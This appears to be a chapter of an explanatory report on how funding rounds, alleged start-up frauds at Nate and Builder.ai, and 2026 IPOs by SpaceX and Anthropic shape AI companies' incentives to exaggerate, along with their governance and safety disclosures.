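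Founders can turn a high valuation into cash through a secondary sale, in which they sell some of their own shares to an investor and the company receives nothing. A founder with 30 million of the start-up's shares could sell 1 million for $10 million and keep the other 29 million. Investors sometimes welcome this, since a founder with money in the bank can more easily refuse an early takeover offer. The sale can also make a founder rich before anyone knows whether the product works.

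Investors in the next funding round can then be the greater fools. An early investor who doubts the AI may buy anyway, expecting a more enthusiastic fund to invest at double the price next year. Cashing out is harder than with listed shares, because new money normally goes to the company. The early investor has to arrange a secondary sale or wait for the whole company to be sold. The later fund may also be less foolish than the price suggests. If its shares come with a right to be repaid first, it can sensibly pay $10 for each of them while believing that everyone else's are worth $8.

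### Nate's hidden workers

Nate, a shopping start-up founded in New York in 2018, offered an app that supposedly used AI to complete a purchase on any retailer's website with a single tap. The SEC (2025) alleges in a civil complaint that people, mostly contractors in the Philippines, placed the orders by hand. Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, also faces criminal charges. He pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025), so the account that follows is alleged.

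In February 2020 an employee of a venture fund asked Saniger how often a human had to step in. He replied that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the sites customers used most. In reality, workers were completing virtually every order manually. The fund invested $4 million in April, a week after another fund had done the same.

Trying the app didn't help potential investors. According to the SEC, Saniger had engineers stand by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through. He also gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so workers could quickly complete any orders those people placed later.

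In June 2021 Nate raised about $34 million more. On June 11 an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". That month, Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares to one of the new investors. If the allegations are true, the sale let him profit before investors learned the real automation rate, much as early vesting lets executives at listed companies do.

Few people inside Nate could have warned the investors. The Justice Department's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* describes a dashboard that displayed the automation rate. Saniger allegedly restricted access to it and told staff the figures were a trade secret. Nate began automating some orders in late 2021, but with simple bots that worked only on particular websites.

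A news article in June 2022 cast doubt on Nate's AI. The company couldn't complete its next funding round and shut down in January 2023. Nothing was left to repay its investors, so even a right to be repaid first would not have helped them.

Nate never had a share price to support or a quarterly forecast to meet. The alleged lies were meant to raise money in two funding rounds, and the company collapsed when it couldn't complete a third.

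### Builder.ai's disputed sales

Builder.ai, a British start-up that promised to use AI to make apps easy to build, was much larger. It raised more than $500 million from investors including Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, according to Sifted's *Builder.ai faced US probe before company collapsed, reports say* (2025), and was once valued at $1.5 billion. It became insolvent in May 2025.

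The main dispute is over Builder.ai's sales. DealStreetAsia's *Potentially bogus sales, revised down revenues triggered Builder.ai collapse*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company cut its sales figures by about three quarters.

| Year | Original sales figure | Revised figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $180 million | About $45 million |
| 2024 | $220 million | About $55 million |

Some of the missing revenue may have come from round-tripping, in which two companies buy from each other mainly to increase their reported sales. If one company sells the other $10 million of software and buys $10 million of marketing from it, neither gains any cash, but each can report $10 million more revenue. If investors value a start-up at eight times its sales, the extra revenue adds $80 million to its valuation.

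Storyboard18's *Builder.ai accused of faking millions in sales through Dailyhunt-owner VerSe dealings* cites unnamed sources who said Builder.ai and VerSe, an Indian media company, billed each other nearly equal amounts. VerSe's co-founder called the allegations "baseless and false" and said VerSe never paid for services it didn't receive. NeuronFeed's *Builder.ai founder Sachin Dev Duggal named in Indian money laundering complaint*, a weak source, reports that Builder.ai and its founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, had also denied misreporting.

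The public record on Builder.ai is thinner than on Nate. Federal agents served a subpoena on the former finance chief in August 2025 as part of a criminal investigation, according to Bloomberg's *Builder.ai Ex-CFO Subpoenaed in US for Auditor Communications* (2025). A subpoena does not establish that anyone did anything wrong. Combs (2025), in *Subpoenas issued before Builder.ai declared insolvency*, quotes a former employee who said investigators were looking into inflated sales. Duggal is separately accused in India of receiving millions of dollars in laundered funds, according to Coyle and Rubenfeld (2026), in *Builder.ai's UK founder faces fraud claim in India*.

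Large investors in a private company should be able to intervene more directly than the scattered shareholders of a listed one, but Builder.ai's investors acted late. In February 2025 one of them, Jungle Ventures, installed its own executive as chief executive and brought in an independent auditor, according to DealStreetAsia's *Builder.ai faked revenue with India's VerSe Innovation through round-tripping*. By then two years of sales figures were in doubt, and within months a lender had seized most of the company's cash.

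Companies outside AI also inflate their figures. Joseph Sanberg, a co-founder of the financial company Aspiration, pleaded guilty to fraud in October 2025. The Justice Department (2026) says that documents used to raise money listed $250 million in available cash when Aspiration had less than $1 million, and that his victims lost at least $248 million. An AI start-up may find such lies easier to tell during a boom, because investors expect its sales to grow at a rate that would look suspicious in other industries.

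### Small investors and private shares

Members of the public can invest in private companies in several ways, even though these companies' investors are supposed to be experts who can look after themselves. One way is through American mutual funds, which held about $7 billion of venture-backed companies by 2017, ten times as much as three years earlier. Another is crowdfunding, which GenesisAI used.

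Small investors who buy existing shares often get ordinary shares. In 2016 the trading site EquityZen offered ordinary shares in Wish, an online shop, at "a 20.6% discount" to the price that recent investors had paid. Those investors' shares came with a right to repayment. Gornall and Strebulaev say the site did not clearly mention this difference. If someone had bought Wish for $750 million, the protected investors would have got their money back and EquityZen's customers would have received nothing. Anyone hoping to own part of a famous AI company before it goes public therefore has reason to ask which class of share is on offer, since a price below that of the last funding round may not be a good deal.

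### Pressure that comes with each funding round

A private company gains much less from a brief burst of excitement. Allbirds' shares soared because thousands of people could buy them at once, while a start-up's investors can take weeks to decide and can ask to see the product. Managers of a private company also have less reason to cut training or customer service just before the end of a quarter.

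At private companies, the temptation to exaggerate about AI builds before a funding round, when a lot depends on a few conversations. Talking more about AI seems to barely move the share price of an ordinary listed company, but at a start-up that is running out of cash, one claim about the technology may determine whether it receives $34 million or closes. Investors could make a single persuasive meeting matter less by releasing the money in stages, as the product passed agreed tests, though this would also give the company more tests to cheat on.

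A private company may also find it easier to hide made-up claims. American private companies generally don't have to publish accounts, and nobody can sell their shares short, so a sceptic who suspects a lie can't profit from exposing it. Pessimistic investors decline to invest, and a single optimist can set the price. Because the shares are hard to resell, that price should include a smaller speculative premium, but this won't protect a buyer who believes a false claim.

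More than two years passed between Saniger's answer about automation and the article that questioned it. The gap was two days when Richtech, a listed company, announced a partnership with Microsoft. Two cases can't establish that private companies hide lies for longer, and a claim about a partner is easier to check than one about software. Private investors can also demand information that no public shareholder would get. At Nate, they would have learned far more from seeing the automation dashboard than from making a test purchase.

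## What changes when an AI developer sells shares to the public?

A company that goes public loses much of the secrecy that let Nate hide its workers, and news can then move its share price every day. Two large American AI developers sold shares to the public in 2026, and a third postponed its sale.

### Who is listed and who is not

SpaceX, which has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026, was the first to go public. Its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, raised $75 billion in June, according to *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (Ruwitch, 2026). Space Daily's *SpaceX went public on Friday in the largest stock market debut* (2026) reports that the shares sold for $135 and ended their first day at about $161.

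Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed on November 19. Its price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that it raised $81.3 billion, the most in any IPO. Private investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. Selling $81.3 billion of new shares at that valuation would have given the buyers 7.8% of the company, while the shares sold in the IPO were about 5.4% of it.

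OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still private. It announced on June 8, when it was valued at $852 billion, that it had confidentially filed for an IPO, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) describes a private sale of shares in November. But OpenAI had not completed a $20 billion round at that valuation by December 2, according to Pritchard's *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

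Sam Altman gave safety as the reason for delaying OpenAI's IPO. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI must be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". Safety was probably not the only reason. Ma also cites a New York Times report that in June OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay, and that a top consideration was the IPO of SpaceX, whose shares jumped and then tumbled afterwards.

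### What a developer may say before the sale

American law limits how a company can promote its shares before an IPO. Until the company files a registration statement with the SEC, it may not offer shares to the public, and publicity meant to excite investors can count as an offer. It may, however, publish a bare notice that it plans an offering. Anthropic published one on June 1, giving no price or number of shares and citing the SEC rule that permits it.

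The announcement that Anthropic (2026) published with its public filing on October 26 named the exchange and the ticker symbol, and said the company would offer shares only through a prospectus, the document that describes the business and its risks. The limits on promoting a share offering still allow normal business, so a developer can release a model and advertise it to customers.

Once the filing has been public for 15 days, managers can pitch the shares to investors in a roadshow. In Anthropic's roadshow video, chief executive Dario Amodei spoke of creating "an age of miracles" and said the company had to manage the technology's risks carefully, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The rules allow managers to be enthusiastic, but investors can compare their claims with the prospectus, for which the company is liable.

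That liability doesn't depend on intent, although directors and the banks that sold the shares can escape it by showing that they investigated properly. In calculating the loss, the law also counts the purchase price only up to the IPO price. Someone who paid $111.50 for an Anthropic share when trading opened, and sold it at $60 after the truth came out, would have lost $51.50 but could recover no more than $23.

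### What the prospectus revealed

To go public, Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts, which are a better check on a developer's claims than a valuation. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reported that its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. It also had a net loss of $80.7 billion. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge that used no cash. The charge arose because investors held convertible notes, and the recorded cost of what Anthropic owed them rose with its valuation.

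An amendment in early November added third-quarter results. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), revenue reached $17.0 billion, but Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing power and went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million. A private company could have announced the revenue without disclosing the loss. Such figures may also put pressure on rivals that haven't gone public, such as OpenAI, because investors can ask them for comparable figures.

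The prospectus must also describe the main risks. According to Franzen, Anthropic warned that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with autonomous AI agents, and that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organization using it. Anthropic also warned that "no single insurer" might be able to cover an AI catastrophe (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO*). These warnings are more specific than most, but they also protect Anthropic if one of the risks comes true.

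After its IPO, a developer must meet the usual reporting rules for listed companies, but it also gains legal protection for its forecasts, including those made on earnings calls. This protection does not cover forecasts made in an IPO, so Anthropic can now talk about future models with less legal risk than it could in its prospectus.

### What a traded price adds

Meanwhile, the reward for good news has grown. Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). At that price, a further 1% rise would add about $17.5 billion to the company's market value.

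Anthropic may well need to sell more shares. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the filing by a writer on AI, reports that the company had $131 billion on hand before the IPO. The IPO brings this to roughly $210 billion. But Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion of computing, about 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. It may still not have to sell more shares, because revenue is growing fast and the computing bills will not all come due at once. If it did sell another $100 billion of shares, pricing them 10% above the first day's close would let it issue about 94 million fewer, worth $9 billion at the closing price.

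Investors already expect fast growth from Anthropic. Mowshowitz describes its third-quarter revenue growth of about 45% in three months as "not good growth", and reports that prediction markets' estimate of the company's value fell by about 4% on the news. Few companies could keep growing that fast for long, so Anthropic's managers could end up in the trap Jensen described.

The first day of trading also resembled the conditions in which speculation raises prices, though one volatile day is weak evidence of a bubble. Only about 5% of Anthropic was for sale, similar to the fraction of Palm sold in 2000, and a commentator quoted by CBS News described "wildly different opinions" about Anthropic's future profits. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer for individual investors. Buyers at the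 opening price had lost 13% by the close. But $81 billion of shares is a large supply in dollars, and short sellers should find it much easier to borrow Anthropic's shares than Palm's.

### When a safety warning is good news for investors

In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic disclosed that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy for progress accelerated by AI. It based this conclusion on the models it expected to build and on its overall rate of progress, as the policy allows. The acceleration it had observed from its current models was not enough to meet the threshold.

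This is a safety disclosure because AI that speeds up AI research could leave people less time to test each model and correct mistakes. A company that waited for proof might act too late, so the policy reasonably counts expected acceleration. But investors may read the same statement as a sign that Anthropic will build better models sooner than its rivals. If they think there is a 10% chance that faster research will make the company worth $5 trillion more, and the statement raises that chance to 11%, it adds $50 billion to Anthropic's market value.

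The timing doesn't show which motive mattered more. November 10 was the first day Anthropic could start its roadshow, but a company about to sell shares also has a legal duty to disclose important facts, and leaving this one out could have misled investors. A company that wanted only to impress them would be unlikely to add that its current models had not met the threshold. An event study can't help either, because Anthropic had no traded shares at the time.

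Anthropic's next actions will be better evidence. If the threshold leads the company to pay for stronger safeguards or delay a profitable model, the statement will have cost it money, unlike an empty boast. If only investors' expectations change, the statement will look more like promotion.

### The critics and Anthropic's answer

On November 18, the day Anthropic set its IPO price, a statement organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to be the first to build it, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organizers also pointed to Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause development unilaterally. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by November 24,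 according to the Center's *AISN #86* (2026).

The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they agree more about Anthropic's inconsistency than about what it should do. The February decision came nine months before the listing, so a traded share price can't have caused it, though competition for private money might have.

Anthropic argues that one company can't usefully slow down alone. According to Ma, Amodei wrote in September that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, and promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as making any slowdown conditional on the rest of the industry joining in. On his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

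Anthropic's argument against pausing is persuasive if less careful rivals would take the lead whenever the company paused, but much less so if Anthropic's own progress makes those rivals hurry. Shareholders gain if Anthropic stays in the lead, which is a good reason to want outsiders to check the argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Critics also disagree about whether talk of danger is a form of promotion. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, wonders whether executives find apocalyptic fears about the future easier to discuss than present concerns. Mowshowitz instead complains that Anthropic's filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. If Anthropic believed that warnings of catastrophe raised its share price, the filing would have been an obvious place for more of them. Investors may like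 hearing that a technology is powerful but dislike hearing that it could bring lawsuits or delays.

### Can Anthropic's directors resist shareholders?

Anthropic designed its ownership to limit shareholders' influence. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share | Yes |
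| N | Mainly business partners | Almost none | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

Public investors can't outvote Anthropic's founders, and a hostile bidder can't buy control of the company. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic normally chooses most of the directors. But Mowshowitz says the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he regards as a good governance body rather than one focused on AI safety.

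Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This protects directors legally if they choose safety over profit, but it doesn't specify how much profit to give up. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over the balance, so members of the public harmed by AI can't enforce it.

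OpenAI's business has also been a public benefit corporation since October 2025, and a nonprofit foundation appoints its directors. OpenAI agreed with state attorneys general that these directors may consider only its mission when deciding questions of safety and security. SpaceX is an ordinary company controlled by Elon Musk.

| Arrangement | Does it bind directors? | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
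| Anthropic's public benefit duty | Yes, but it leaves the balance to them | By default, the board and a majority of votes |
| The trust's power to elect most of Anthropic's board | No, it only decides who they are | The founders and employees acting together |
| The founders' 50.1% vote at Anthropic | No | The departure of enough founders |
| OpenAI's mission-only rule for safety decisions | Yes | A new agreement with the attorneys general |
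| Musk's control of SpaceX | No | Musk's own decision to give it up |

Musk can ignore impatient shareholders at least as easily as Anthropic's founders can, but he has no duty to use that freedom for safety. A company can also drop a legal duty with little publicity. xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation and had dropped that status by May 2024, as CNBC reported in 2025. It was private at the time, so pressure from public shareholders wasn't the reason.

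Anthropic's founders have voting control, so they can't lose a takeover battle, but they may still want a high share price to pay for computing power. They also need to keep employees who own shares. Under the sale plan in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, existing holders would sell about 24 million of the 825 million shares, for roughly $2 billion at $83 each. Insiders usually have to wait several months after an IPO before selling more. If pay in shares affects Anthropic as it affects other companies, employees and executives will most want good news around the dates when they can sell.

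### Predictions for listed developers

No one has evidence yet of how Anthropic will behave as a listed company. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts that investors will press it for steady growth and profit, and that customers will notice changes in its prices and products. This is plausible, but Forrester sells advice to those customers, and Anthropic's private investors wanted growth too. Bernstein's study of newly listed technology companies suggests a different risk, that Anthropic's research will become less original.

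If Stein's model applies to AI developers, they will keep building data centres but cut safety tests whose absence outsiders would not notice. Evaluators working inside the companies could reveal these cuts if they can publish their findings.
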